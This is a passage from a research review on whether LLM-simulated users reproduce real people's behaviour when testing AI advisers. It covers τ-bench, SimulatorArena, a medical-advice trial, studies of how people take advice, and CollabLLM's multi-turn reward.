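| US, African American Vernacular English, 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
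| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |

The difference in success between the two American dialects remained statistically significant after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was largest among people aged 55 and over, at 52.1% versus 33.4%, though this comparison includes the group of 22. Because the researchers recruited White speakers of one dialect and Black speakers of the other, they cannot separate the effect of dialect from other differences between the groups. The differences between countries were not significant.

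Smaller differences in calibration error deserve less weight. A group of 40 people doing four tasks each gives about 27 conversations per difficulty level, so chance alone would produce an error of 7 or 8 points even for a perfect simulator. The difference between Kenya (15.6) and India (18.9) could easily be noise. The difference between the two dialects (11.7 and 20.3) is based on about three times as many people per group. It arises because the assistant did 11 points worse with one group than with the other, and a single simulated success rate cannot match both.

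Changing the simulated customer's prompt reduced the error for some groups and increased it for others. When Seshadri and colleagues told the simulated customer to use "please" and "thank you" sparingly, the error fell by 4.9 points for speakers of African American English and by 6.2 for Indian participants, but rose by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English. The instruction also moved 11 of the 18 tasks to a different difficulty level. In another test, giving the simulator a local name and city, such as Ramesh from Mumbai, reduced the error by 7.9 points for India but increased it by 8.6 for Kenya.

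### The User-Sim Index

The second study, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, used all 165 τ-bench tasks, covering the shop and the airline, with GPT-5.2 as the assistant. Three separate groups, 451 people in total, completed every task once. Both the participants and the simulators rated the assistant afterwards.

The assistant succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people. It did better with most of the ordinary chat models as customers, succeeding in up to 77.8% of conversations. The researchers attribute this to chat models' cooperative habits, which make the test easier. The assistant's success rate was below 63.6% with all four models trained specially to simulate users or sound human, but the researchers attribute this to the models' trouble following complicated instructions. UserLM, for example, sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent.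 A group of simulated customers could therefore match the human success rate even if some were too helpful and others were confused.

The team also compared the behavior of people and simulators. Messages of three words or fewer made up 29% of people's messages and 1% of GPT-4o's. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, and people were polite in 15.3% of theirs. GPT-4o expressed uncertainty twice as often (14.6% against 7.3%). When something went wrong, it changed its request more often (19.1% against 8.4%), while people were more likely to complain.

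The User-Sim Index combines such counts into a score from 0 to 100. For each behaviour, the researchers compare the simulator's rate M with the human rate H:

similarity = 100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H)

GPT-4o's similarity score for politeness is 2 × 15.3 / (49 + 15.3), or 48 out of 100. The index is the average of six numbers: the average similarity in each of four areas (style, how the user shares information, how the user asks for clarification, and reactions to errors), the agreement between simulated and human ratings, and 100 minus the calibration error in points. Comparing groups of people with each other gives 92.7. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7 and GPT-4o scored 71.2.

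The index is useful for spotting unrealistic behaviour, but less useful for choosing a simulator to estimate a success rate. Its six parts have equal weight, but the calibration part lies between 80 and 92 for 29 of the 31 simulators, while the style part ranges from 22 to 61. Differences in the index therefore come mostly from behaviour. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came 28th even though its calibration error of 8.1 points was as low as the error between groups of people, while GPT-5.1 came fourth with an error of 17.2 points. The index also compares averages, so a simulator whose customers are all moderately polite could match a population in which some people are very polite and others are rude.

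The index scores simulators' ratings separately from their behaviour, and the simulators did poorly on both. GPT-5.1, which the researchers examined in detail, rated the assistant 1.11 points more human-like than people did on a three-point scale. It also gave higher ratings than people did for willingness to use the assistant again, but slightly lower ratings for whether the assistant had completed the task.

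τ-bench's own measure of success didn't match people's opinions either. Of the conversations that it counted as failures, participants considered 70.6% successful, and they called a third of its successes failed or only partly successful. The official score can't recognise an assistant that correctly refuses a request and explains why. Even a simulator that reproduced the human success rate exactly would not tell a developer how many customers thought they had got what they wanted.

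The human data in these comparisons has weaknesses too. Participants played customers from written instructions, and in the second study a GPT-5 judge discarded conversations in which they seemed to play the role badly. When the researchers checked the judge on 51 conversations, it rejected 6 of the 40 that a researcher had accepted. The filter was meant to remove careless work but may also have removed some of the more difficult customers, which would make the gap look smaller than it is.

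### Does the simulator pick the better adviser?

Developers often need to know only which of two advisers is better, not their exact scores. If a simulator adds ten points to every adviser's score, the ranking is still right. But simulated users who are easier to help than real people don't raise every adviser's score equally. Suppose adviser A asks good questions and succeeds with 60% of people, while B rarely asks anything and succeeds with 50%. If simulated users volunteer everything at the start, A's questions no longer matter, and A might rise to 75% and B to 78%.

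Neither τ-bench study can show whether this happens, because each tested only one assistant with people. The second team repeated its test of five simulators with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the assistant, but found only that their ranking stayed largely the same.

In *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) paid 107 people to talk with nine language models, either to get help with a maths problem or to write a document such as an email, story or blog post. The participants chose their own problems and topics, and rated the assistant from 1 to 10 after each conversation. The 909 conversations lasted more than 20 minutes on average.

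GPT-4o then played the users in conversations with the same nine models, and a separate copy of GPT-4o rated these conversations on the same scale. To measure agreement, the researchers divided the conversations for each task into 27 groups, one for each combination of model and difficulty level (or type of document). They averaged the human and the simulated ratings within each group and calculated Spearman's rank correlation between the two sets of averages. The correlation is 1 if both sets put the groups in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

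With a basic prompt that asked the simulator to think before writing, the correlation was 0.61 for maths and 0.55 for documents. Adding a profile of the real user raised the correlations to 0.77 and 0.70. If the ratings roughly follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.61 means the simulator puts a random pair of groups in the right order about 72% of the time, and a correlation of 0.77 means about 79%.

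The best profile to give the simulator depended on the task. For maths, a description of how the person interacted was enough, for example how long their messages were, whether they asked for clarification and how they gave feedback. For documents, the simulator also needed the person's writing habits and preferences for the document. A profile of writing habits alone had little effect on agreement. Giving the simulator more details also made it worse at following each one.

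Some of the remaining disagreement comes from the judge rather than the simulated user. When GPT-4o rated the real conversations, its ratings correlated with people's at 0.83 for maths and 0.89 for document writing. With simulated users, the correlations fell to 0.77 and 0.70. The drop was much larger in writing, where a real person brings background and tastes that a profile can only partly capture. Using Gemini 2.0 Flash instead of GPT-4o to play the writers raised the writing correlation to 0.74.

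This kind of agreement is less useful than it sounds for a developer comparing two similar advisers. The 27 groups contain only nine assistants, and some of the correlation may arise because both people and simulated users give lower ratings on harder problems. For documents, people rated all the assistants about equally except Microsoft's two small Phi-3 models, which they rated lower, so a simulator could match people's ratings well mainly by recognising that those two were weaker.

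The profiles may also contain information about how the conversations turned out, because GPT-4o extracted them from the same conversations that the simulator later re-enacted. Tennenholtz and colleagues found this problem in simulators built from finished conversations. The agreement may therefore look better than it would for a new assistant.

Dou and colleagues then used their best simulators to rank 18 assistants, including models released after they had collected the human ratings. GPT-5 came first, with a maths tutoring score of 8.89, against 8.87 for GPT-4.1 and 8.84 for GPT-4o. Nobody checked the newer models' scores against human ratings, and the differences at the top are much too small for a simulator with a correlation of 0.77 to detect reliably. Detecting them with human ratings would also take a large sample, because when two participants worked on the same maths problem with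 the same assistant, their ratings differed by more than one point in 56% of cases, and in 35% only one of them reached the right answer.

### Do people run into the same faults?

Simulated users can produce the same scores and rankings as real users even when the simulated conversations fail for different reasons. A developer who wants to improve an adviser, rather than choose one, needs to know why conversations with real users fail.

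Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people, matched for difficulty, and judged who was responsible for each failure. The assistant alone was responsible for 48.9% of the failures with simulated customers but only 24.5% of those with people. The customer alone was responsible for 40.0% of the simulated failures and 62.2% of the human ones. With simulated customers, the assistant more often left out information or gave the wrong information, while with people it more often took unnecessary actions. A developer who saw only the simulated failures would work on the assistant's accuracy and miss the difficulty of dealing with customers who are unclear.

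One pair of conversations from the second τ-bench study shows how this can happen. A person returning an air purifier, asked for a name and postcode, typed only "Daiki Johnson 80273". The assistant failed to verify the account and had to ask again, and the customer later didn't know which order was meant. The exchange took eight customer messages. When GPT-4o played the customer on the same task, it answered in full sentences. The assistant found the order at once and finished after three customer messages, so it got no practice in recovering from a failed login.

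But some of the human failures may be artefacts too. Participants were given instructions with several conditions, such as which item to exchange if the preferred one was out of stock. A participant who overlooks a condition counts as having caused the failure, although a person shopping for themselves would know what they wanted. Real users also make mistakes that these instructions rule out, such as changing their minds. The 62.2% is evidence that people's messages cause problems, but not an estimate of how often real customers cause them.

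Nobody has compared simulated users' scores with people's scores on the discharge and dementia tests. Jang and colleagues had two emergency doctors chat with 48 of the simulated patients and rate whether they fitted their roles. They also compared the judge's grades with doctors' grades. These checks can show that the simulated patients are plausible and the judge's grades are reasonable, but only a test with real patients can show whether the same explanations confuse them. For example, the finding that distrustful and anxious patients understand less might be true of real patients, or it might result from how Llama 3.3 plays distrust.

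### The case for simulated tests

Simulated tests are most convincing as a way to find faults early. If an adviser leaves out a drug's side effects with a patient who speaks clearly and answers every question, it is unlikely to do better with someone who is tired and vague. Because an easy user is a lenient test for faults like this, passing it is only weak evidence that the adviser will do well with more difficult users.

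An assistant that fails a task with simulated users can still succeed at it with people. Seshadri and colleagues tested an assistant with people on tasks it had never solved with a simulated customer, and it solved 30.8% of them. The simulated user also caused 40% of the simulated failures. A developer therefore has to read the failed transcripts to check whether the adviser was at fault before changing it. This is still far easier than finding the fault once people are using the adviser.

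Comparing versions is the other strong use of simulated users. In Dou and colleagues' study, a maths conversation cost about 9 cents with a simulated user given a profile and $5.33 with a person. At those prices, testing ten versions of a tutor on 50 problems each would cost $45 with simulated users and $2,665 with people, who would also need more than 160 hours. Every version is also tested with the same simulated users, so the simulator's errors partly cancel if the versions behave similarly. They cancel less if one version asks more questions or pushes harder, because the simulator may respond unrealistically to that change.

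*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* recommends using simulators for broad comparisons and then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks, with easy and hard ones from each domain. Developers should report whether the ranking and main conclusions stay the same, and they can use the human results to correct the simulated scores statistically. Running the test with several simulators costs less than testing with people and shows whether a result depends on one model or prompt. It doesn't replace the human check, because chat models share many habits and can all be wrong in the same direction.

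A human check on an adviser would also have to measure whether people act on the advice, which none of these comparisons did. The τ-bench customers already knew what they wanted, and Dou and colleagues' participants rated the help they got, so neither group had to decide whether to follow advice. Even a simulator that matched them perfectly could be wrong about that decision.

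## Whether simulated users take advice as people do

Measuring whether someone took advice is harder than measuring whether a task succeeded, because people often do what an adviser recommends for reasons of their own. Researchers who study how people take advice use several measures to deal with this, and a simulated user can match people on one measure but not on another.

### Measuring uptake

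One way to measure how people take advice is to ask for the same decision twice. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, had 400 people answer hard reasoning questions from the US law-school admission test and estimate how many beans were in a jar. After each answer, participants saw advice written by GPT-4o and answered again. The share of answers that change is the switch rate.

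Bo and colleagues had people answer before seeing the advice, because people who see the question and the advice together have less reason to think for themselves, which can exaggerate how much they rely on advice. They also paid a bonus for correct answers, both before and after the advice. A test with simulated users needs a first answer too. If a simulated user would have gone to the doctor anyway, its agreement with an adviser who recommends a doctor doesn't show that the advice influenced it.

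The researchers deliberately made some of the advice in the experiment wrong, to see whether people followed good advice and rejected bad advice. They tried three ways of making participants more careful, one of which was a warning to check the answer. These made participants rely less on wrong advice, but generally less on right advice too. A simulated user therefore has to match people separately on good and bad advice, since the overall rate at which people switch their answers combines the two.

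When the answer is a number, researchers can also measure how far the person moved. The weight of advice is

WoA = (second answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

If someone guesses that a jar holds 300 chickpeas, hears an estimate of 400 and settles on 350, the weight of advice is 50 / 100, or 0.5. Ignoring the advice gives 0 and adopting it gives 1. The measure becomes unstable when the advice is close to the first answer. A person who moves from 390 to 420 after hearing 400 has a weight of 3.

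Simulated users can also match people's average weight of advice without responding as people do. Some people keep their own answer and others adopt the adviser's, so the distribution of individual weights can have two peaks, one near 0 and one near 1. Suppose ten people guess 300 and are advised 400, and five keep their guess while five switch to 400. Their average weight is 0.5, the same as if ten simulated users all answered 350. One of the jars in the experiment held 403 chickpeas, and the bonus went to guesses within 10% of the true count. For that jar, five of the ten people would earn the bonus, compared with none of the simulated users.

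Neither measure suits decisions that people make weeks later, such as whether to change jobs. For these decisions, researchers usually ask people whether they followed the advice, and the answers depend on memory, honesty and what each person counts as following it. A stricter method attaches real money to the decision, so that a person who says the advice was convincing has to pay to act on it.

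### The medical-advice trial

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues compared simulated and human decisions on the same medical cases. They gave each of 1,298 UK adults up to two of ten written scenarios, such as one in which a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a very bad headache at the cinema. Participants chose what to do, on a five-step scale from self-care to an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right step for each scenario, and four others had listed the conditions worth considering.

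Bean and colleagues randomly assigned participants to one of four groups. Three groups each used a different chatbot (OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+). The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each group gave 600 responses. The researchers also tested the three models on the scenarios directly, and repeated the experiment with GPT-4o in place of the participants.

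| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right step |
|---|---|---|
| The three models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People who used a chatbot chose the right step about as often as the control group and were less likely to name a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high, so its rate was at most about 48%. A developer who compared the simulated patients' 60.7% with that rate would conclude that a chatbot beats an ordinary web search for this task, although real people did better with the web search.

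The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of their conversations with people, but in 95% of their answers when given the full scenario. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the transcripts and found that 16 participants gave only part of the necessary information at first. Seven of the 16 added more later. One participant with the gallstones scenario, for example, left out where the pain was, how bad it was and how often it came.

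A relevant condition came up in 69% of conversations but appeared in at most 34.5% of people's final answers. The good advice was hard to pick out, so this gap doesn't show that people stubbornly ignored it. The chatbots mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. People named an average of 1.33 in their answers, of which 38.7% were correct, so they chose only slightly better than someone picking at random from the chatbots' suggestions.

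The chatbots were also inconsistent. Two participants described symptoms of a brain haemorrhage to GPT-4o in very similar words, though only one said the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o correctly told that person to seek emergency care but told the other to lie down in a dark room.

### Why the simulated patients did better

GPT-4o played every simulated patient. It had ten conversations with each chatbot about each scenario, 300 in total. Its instructions were to act as a patient with no medical knowledge, put the scenario into everyday language, keep messages short and not invent symptoms.

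The simulated patients reproduced some of the difficulty. The rate of naming relevant conditions fell from 94.9% for the models alone to 60.7% with simulated patients, roughly half the drop that Bean and colleagues saw with people. But the simulated patients chose the right step 57.3% of the time, about as often as the models did alone.

The simulated patients were also far too consistent. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and chatbot, either all ten chose the right step or all ten chose a wrong one. People with the same scenario and chatbot often disagreed. A developer would see scenarios that look completely safe or completely hopeless, even though most would fall somewhere in between with real people.

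The simulated scores also did not predict which scenarios people would find hard. For each chatbot, the researchers fitted a line predicting the human score from the simulated score across the ten scenarios. For choosing the right step, the slopes were 0.33 for GPT-4o, 0.31 for Llama 3 and 0.20 for Command R+. A slope of 0.33 means that when simulated patients scored 10 points higher on a scenario, people scored 3.3 points higher on average. For naming conditions, the slopes were −0.01, −0.17 and −0.01, in the same order.

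When nearly all the simulated scores are 0 or 100 and the human scores are less extreme, the slope will be well below 1 even if the simulation puts the scenarios in the right order. Ten scenarios per chatbot also leave wide margins of error, from ±0.25 to ±0.38 for the right step and up to ±0.51 for conditions. A modest relationship for conditions could therefore exist without showing up, but it would be of little use to a developer who wants to know which cases will go wrong.

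Bean and colleagues did not test why GPT-4o did better than people in the patient's role, but the set-up suggests two possible reasons. The simulated patient had the written scenario for every message, so it could easily restate any detail, while a person may not know which details matter. GPT-4o could probably also recognise a good suggestion that a layperson would miss, since on its own it chose the right step in 64.7% of cases.

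The simulated patients also all used the same model with the same prompt. Among the human participants, one held back symptoms to test the chatbot, and several mainly asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause. Two others seem to have trusted the chatbot because it sounded human, and one of them said "the AI seemed pretty confident". A single prompt is unlikely to produce this range of behaviour.

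The trial therefore counts against a simple role-playing simulator, the kind used in earlier medical research. It is weaker evidence about a simulator with varied profiles or one fine-tuned on real users' messages, since Bean and colleagues tested neither. They published their data, so other developers can run their own simulators on the same ten scenarios and compare the results with people's.

The human results have limits too. The participants were not ill, and each received a flat £2.25, so a frightened patient might read the advice more or less carefully than they did. The chatbots were models from 2024. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks, but consider it unclear whether the people using them would also do better. A newer chatbot that asks about the missing symptoms could reduce the first loss, but people would still have to choose among its suggestions.

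### What people do after personal advice

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) studied people's own problems, whereas the medical participants made decisions for invented patients. The team, mostly from the UK government's AI Security Institute, recruited 2,302 people in the UK for a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, and a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 95% came back and said whether they had followed the advice.

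In the trial, 75.6% of people who had asked for personal advice said they had followed it, as did 59.5% of people who had only chatted about hobbies, a difference of 16 points. Chats about hobbies can also include suggestions that are easy to follow, such as a new recipe, and people may tend to say yes when a researcher asks whether they followed advice. The trial cannot separate these explanations, but either way the 75.6% overstates how much the personal advice changed what people did.

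A simulated user that followed advice 76% of the time would match the overall rate without necessarily behaving like these people. The differences within the data would be harder to match. In conversations about health, 73.0% of people reported following the advice, compared with 64.8% for careers. People reported following advice most often on problems of medium severity, though 62% still did so on the problems they rated most severe. Giving GPT-4o access to a person's details and survey answers raised the rate from 73.6% to 77.7%, but the uncertainty range for that increase runs from almost zero to 8 points.

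The delay is difficult to simulate. A simulated user decides as soon as the conversation ends, while these participants had weeks to forget the advice, change their minds or find that the gym was too expensive. A simulated decision is closer to the answers they gave right after the conversation, when Luettgau and colleagues asked whether they intended to follow the advice. But people don't always do what they intend, so a model that reproduced those intentions would probably overstate how often people followed the advice.

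Two to three weeks later, the people who had received personal advice reported no greater well-being than those who had talked about hobbies. A developer who rewards an adviser for uptake would still score these conversations highly, because people followed the advice.

People also vary in how they use the same adviser. Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, gave 111 people a puzzle from the board game Othello and an assistant that knew the best next move and would give it on request. One player asked "where?!", followed by "now?" four times, and narrowly won. Another never asked for a move, lost badly, and then tied for the best score on two later puzzles without the assistant. Participants who did better with the assistant tended to do worse without it (a correlation of −0.31). This is only an association, but a simulated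 user with one fixed way of taking advice would not reproduce it.

### Advice with money at stake

Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, measured uptake of advice with a real payment. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided in advance how much of the prize they would keep and how much would go to a malaria charity. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and some did not discuss it. Those who had a conversation stated a non-binding preference beforehand.

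People rated the chatbot about 0.9 standard deviations higher than the human advisers, both for how convincing the advice was and for how trustworthy the adviser was. However, the amounts participants gave did not differ significantly, averaging £25.80 after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice. People's first preference strongly predicted their final one.

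AI advice may affect donations, since the data fit anything from a drop of about £10 to a rise of about £1 in the chatbot group compared with the group that had no advice. The chatbot's only instruction was to stay on the topic of the donation, so the experiment also doesn't show what effect a chatbot trying to persuade would have. Still, a developer who relied on participants' ratings would have expected the chatbot to influence decisions more than the human advisers did, and there was no sign of this in the donations.

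The chatbot affirmed the person's plan in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. When it suggested an amount, the average was £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90.

Maier and colleagues then asked the model for the decision without a conversation. It gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts, both when the prompt told it to act as the adviser and when the prompt told it to act as the participant. Developers create simulated users with the second kind of prompt. People who decided without advice gave less than a third of that amount, and their answers varied widely.

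Twenty attempts with one model and a short prompt are a small test, and a persona with rent to pay might donate less. But a language model loses nothing by giving away £97, so it isn't tempted to keep the money as a person would be. A simulated participant who starts at £97 also can't be persuaded to give more, so a simulated test would show no difference between an adviser who encourages giving and one who says nothing. The same could happen with any advice that is easy to approve of but unpleasant to carry out, such as exercising every morning.

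### Predicting people's choices

Pilli and Nallur (2026), in *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, tested whether language models make the same choices as people after a conversation. They had 1,648 people talk to a chatbot, which first asked either easy questions about their preferences or a chain of comparisons that were hard to keep in mind. It then presented one of six classic choice problems. Some test the framing effect, in which people choose differently when the same options are worded differently. Others test status quo bias, the tendency to stay with the option described as current.

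The researchers gave several language models each participant's age, sex, country and other background details, together with the conversation up to the choice, and had each model answer as that participant. This tested whether a model can stand in for a person who makes a decision at the end of a chat. That is a step that comes before testing whether the model takes advice as that person would, which the study could not do because the chatbot recommended nothing.

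GPT-4.1 predicted individuals' choices well on some problems and poorly on others. The conversation helped it most on a choice between driving and public transport, raising its accuracy from 47% with only the person's background to 63%. On a problem about investments, the conversation raised its accuracy from 62% to 76%. It was right 60% of the time on the choice between two risky plans and 48% of the time on a restaurant problem. Guessing between two options would be right 50% of the time.

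A bad simulation can also predict individuals with high accuracy, as Pilli and Nallur point out. If 75% of people follow a piece of advice, a simulated user who always follows it predicts individuals correctly 75% of the time, but the simulated uptake is 100%.

Pilli and Nallur therefore also compared the size of the biases in people and in models. They used Cohen's h, which measures the gap between two proportions p₁ and p₂:

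h = 2 arcsin √p₁ − 2 arcsin √p₂

In a problem about academic job offers, people's status quo bias after an easy conversation was 0.46, while GPT-4.1's was 2.78 when the prompt told it only that it was a participant in a research study. If both pairs of proportions are centred on 50%, a gap of 0.46 is the difference between 39% and 61%, and 2.78 is the difference between 1% and 99%. The model's bias was in the same direction as people's but much stronger. This also happened on several other problems, but not all. On a budget problem after a hard conversation, for example, GPT-4.1's bias was 0.89, close to people's 0.79.

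Part of the exaggeration may arise because the researchers ran the models at temperature 0, which makes a model give its most likely answer every time. A model that assigns an option a 60% probability for every participant will then choose it for all of them. Sampling answers in proportion to their probabilities would lead the model to choose that option for about 60% of participants. Developers of simulated users should therefore check the temperature before attributing the exaggeration to the model, although sampling cannot fix probabilities that are wrong.

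Instructing models to be more human made them less like people. When a prompt told GPT-4.1 to be "highly susceptible to cognitive biases" and to rely on intuition, it showed a bias in 11 of 12 comparisons, while people showed a bias in 6 of them. Chat models similarly exaggerate written personas.

Newer models were not better at matching people's biases. With the plain prompt, GPT-4.1 matched people on whether a bias was present in 9 of the 12 comparisons, and GPT-5 in only 4. A simulator that showed a bias every time would have matched in 6. Twelve comparisons are too few to rank models with any confidence, but they give no reason to expect a more capable model to simulate people's decisions more realistically.

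### How language models take advice

Other researchers study how language models respond to advice when the models aren't role-playing a person. The results matter here because a model may keep its usual tendencies when it simulates a user.

In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) asked four models yes/no questions and added a line reporting how friends, experts or other language models had answered. The reported answer was wrong half of the time. The models followed experts much more readily than the other sources. On reading-comprehension questions, they gave the wrong answer in 36.5% of cases when it was attributed to nine experts, compared with 16.0% when it was attributed to nine other language models.

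The models got 10–12% of these questions wrong without any advice, so some of this agreement is coincidence. After subtracting it, wrong advice from other models misled them in about 5% of cases and wrong advice from experts in about 25%. Answers from friends had about as much effect as answers from other models. On moral questions, where the models were less reliable even without advice, they gave the experts' wrong answer 63.9% of the time.

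People also give more weight to experts, so deference alone does not make a model a bad simulated user. Bajaj and Tiganj had no human participants, so their experiment cannot show whether the models defer more than people do. It does show that the adviser's label can change a model's answer when the advice stays the same. A simulated patient might therefore follow the same recommendation much more often when the adviser calls itself a cardiologist. A developer can check for this by running the same conversation with and without the title and comparing the title's effect on the model with its effect on people.

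When the advice is a number and comes from two sources, researchers need a different version of the weight of advice. Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha (2025), in *Human aversion?*, gave GPT-4 two predictions of the same quantity and asked for a final one. The weight on source i, where j is the other source, is

weightᵢ = |predictionⱼ − final| / (|predictionᵢ − final| + |predictionⱼ − final|)

If a person predicts 40, an algorithm predicts 60 and GPT-4 answers 55, the weight on the person's prediction is 5 / 20, or 25%, and the weight on the algorithm's is 75%.

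When both sources had made large errors, GPT-4 gave a prediction labelled as human about 1.5 percentage points less weight than one from an unidentified source. Feng and colleagues call this human aversion, but the effect is tiny compared with the variation of around 20 points from one prediction to the next. Their estimates also don't support well their claim that GPT-4 penalizes people's mistakes more than an algorithm's, since the extra penalty for an error was 0.063 points for people and 0.075 for algorithms.

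GPT-4's stated trust didn't match its behaviour. It rated the human and the unidentified source about equally trustworthy but gave the human less weight. Many simulated users rate the adviser at the end of a conversation, but those ratings don't reliably measure whether they took the advice. The donation study found a much larger mismatch in people, who rated the chatbot as more convincing but donated no differently. The two mismatches may not be alike, so a simulated user could fail to reproduce people's ratings, their decisions and the relationship between them.

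### The case for simulated decisions

Some results are more encouraging. Pilli and Nallur cite several studies in which language models reproduced groups' average biases. They also cite Park and colleagues, who interviewed about 1,000 people and built a simulated version of each from the interview. The simulations predicted the real people's responses to surveys, personality tests and experimental tasks with high accuracy. In Liang and colleagues' shopping task, simulated and human purchases matched 95% of the time.

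These results show that a language model can capture a good deal about how people choose, especially when given detailed information about a particular person. An age and an occupation provide very little of this information. Removing the participants' background details from Pilli and Nallur's prompts hardly changed how well GPT-4.1 reproduced people's biases, which suggests that the kind of information in a prompt matters more than whether it includes a persona. Simulated advice-takers based on interviews might well be more realistic than those based on job titles.

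But predicting an answer to a survey question is easier than simulating uptake, because everyone gets the same question. In a conversation, the user's messages affect the advice. In the medical trial, people left out symptoms, so the chatbot gave them worse suggestions to choose from. A simulator that chose among suggestions exactly as people do would still get uptake wrong if it reported every symptom. Errors at the two stages compound. If simulated users get good advice 90% of the time and follow it 80% of the time, their uptake of good advice is 72%. If real people get good advice 70% of the time and follow it 50% of the time, their uptake is 35%.

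The shopping task removes much of this difficulty because each customer has a fixed requirement and chooses from a short list of products. Someone deciding whether to leave a job has no such list and may not know what they want until they have talked about it. The £97 donations illustrate that the more a decision depends on effort, money or fear, the less a language model has at stake when it plays the person.

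Researchers could test whether simulated copies built from interviews take advice as the people they copy do. They would interview people, record what each one intends to do about a real problem, and have both the person and the simulated copy talk to the same adviser. They could then compare the two conversations and decisions and, a few weeks later, check the decisions against what the person actually did. Some participants should talk to a bad adviser, because a copy that only repeats the person's first intention would look accurate whenever the advice barely changed the person's plans.

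## Rewarding a reply by the conversation that follows it

Someone writes to an AI adviser: "lower back killing me 3 weeks now, dr or wait?" The adviser can immediately tell the person to keep moving and see a doctor if the pain lasts, or it can first ask whether the pain began with an injury. If the person fell at work, asking leads to better advice. But the question itself contains no advice, so a judge who compares only the two replies will probably prefer the immediate answer.

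Developers train chat models largely on comparisons in which raters read the conversation so far and rank several candidates for the next reply. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (Zhang, Knox and Choi, 2024) suggests that this may be why chat models rarely ask clarifying questions, since raters who see only the next reply may prefer a complete answer that guesses what the user meant. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Lang, Calandriello and colleagues, 2024) adds that raters can hardly know whether asking was better without seeing the user's answer and how the chatbot uses it.

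Zhang and colleagues also have some evidence for this. They trained language models to ask clarifying questions about ambiguous factual queries, then trained them further on preferences between questions. They scored the final answers by F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of the model's answers that are right with the share of the right answers it finds. Llama 3 scored 31.5 before the preference training. It scored 30.9 when a reward model trained on 3.8 million comparisons of single replies chose the preferred questions, and 36.5 when the preferred questions were those that led to the right answer. Llama 2 scored 25.9 before the preference training, 28.3 with the single-reply preferences and 32.8 with the outcome-based ones.

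Scoring the whole conversation, as GRPO does, removes the bias against questions but gives every reply the same credit. To judge whether a particular question was worth asking, a developer needs to estimate what would have happened with and without it.

### The multi-turn reward in CollabLLM

A simulated user can supply that estimate, because a simulated conversation can restart from any point. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, score each reply by letting the conversation run on after it, several times, and averaging the results. Write h for the conversation so far, m for the adviser's reply, g for the user's goal and f for a possible continuation. The multi-turn reward is

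MR(m) = E[ R(h + m + f, g) ]

where E is the average over the continuations f that might follow m, and R is a score for the conversation as a whole. That score is

R = S + J − min(λ × tokens, 1)

S measures success at the task. A program extracts the final solution from the conversation and compares it with a reference, for example by running the finished code against tests. J is an LLM judge's rating, from 0 to 1, of qualities such as how engaging the conversation was. The last term is a penalty of λ for each token (a word or piece of a word) that the user has to read or write.

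For the coding and maths tasks, λ is 0.0005, so the penalty reaches its maximum of 1 at 2,000 tokens. Suppose a coding conversation produces working code (S = 1), gets a rating of 0.6 from the judge and runs to 1,200 tokens. Its score is 1 + 0.6 − 0.6 = 1.0. A conversation that produces broken code in 400 tokens but gets a rating of 0.9 scores 0 + 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. One that produces working code in 2,000 tokens and gets a rating of 0.2 scores 1 + 0.2 − 1 = 0.2. Because the three parts are added together, a conversation that fails the task can outscore one that succeeds if it is shorter and rated higher.

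Simulating every conversation to its end would take a lot of computation, so Wu and colleagues look ahead only a fixed number of turns, w, where a turn is one user message and one reply. With w = 0, the method scores the reply on its own. They tried windows of 1, 2 and 3 turns on a document-writing task, and longer windows generally gave better results. They used 2 turns for all three of their tasks and simulated three continuations per reply. The short window is a drawback for advice, because if an adviser needs four questions to understand why someone wants to leave a job, the simulation that follows the first question ends before any advice appears.

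Wu and colleagues compare ways of scoring two replies to a request for a function that splits a text file into words. One reply was code that also converted everything to lower case and deleted common words, which the user hadn't asked for. The other was a question about what the user wanted. An LLM judge of helpfulness preferred the code, although the code was wrong. Both replies scored zero on task success alone, since the question contained no code. The question scored slightly higher than the code when the judge's engagement rating and the length penalty were added, and much higher when the scoring looked two or three turns ahead.

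### The procedure, step by step

GPT-4o-mini plays the user. Its prompt contains the hidden goal, such as an article that the user would be happy to end up with, and tells it to be vague at first, make occasional mistakes and stay in character. When the developers generate training data in advance, the procedure is:

1. Start from the conversation so far, which ends with a message from the simulated user.
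2. Have the assistant write several candidate replies.
3. After each candidate, let the simulated user and the assistant continue for up to two turns. Do this three times per candidate.
4. Score each continued conversation with R.
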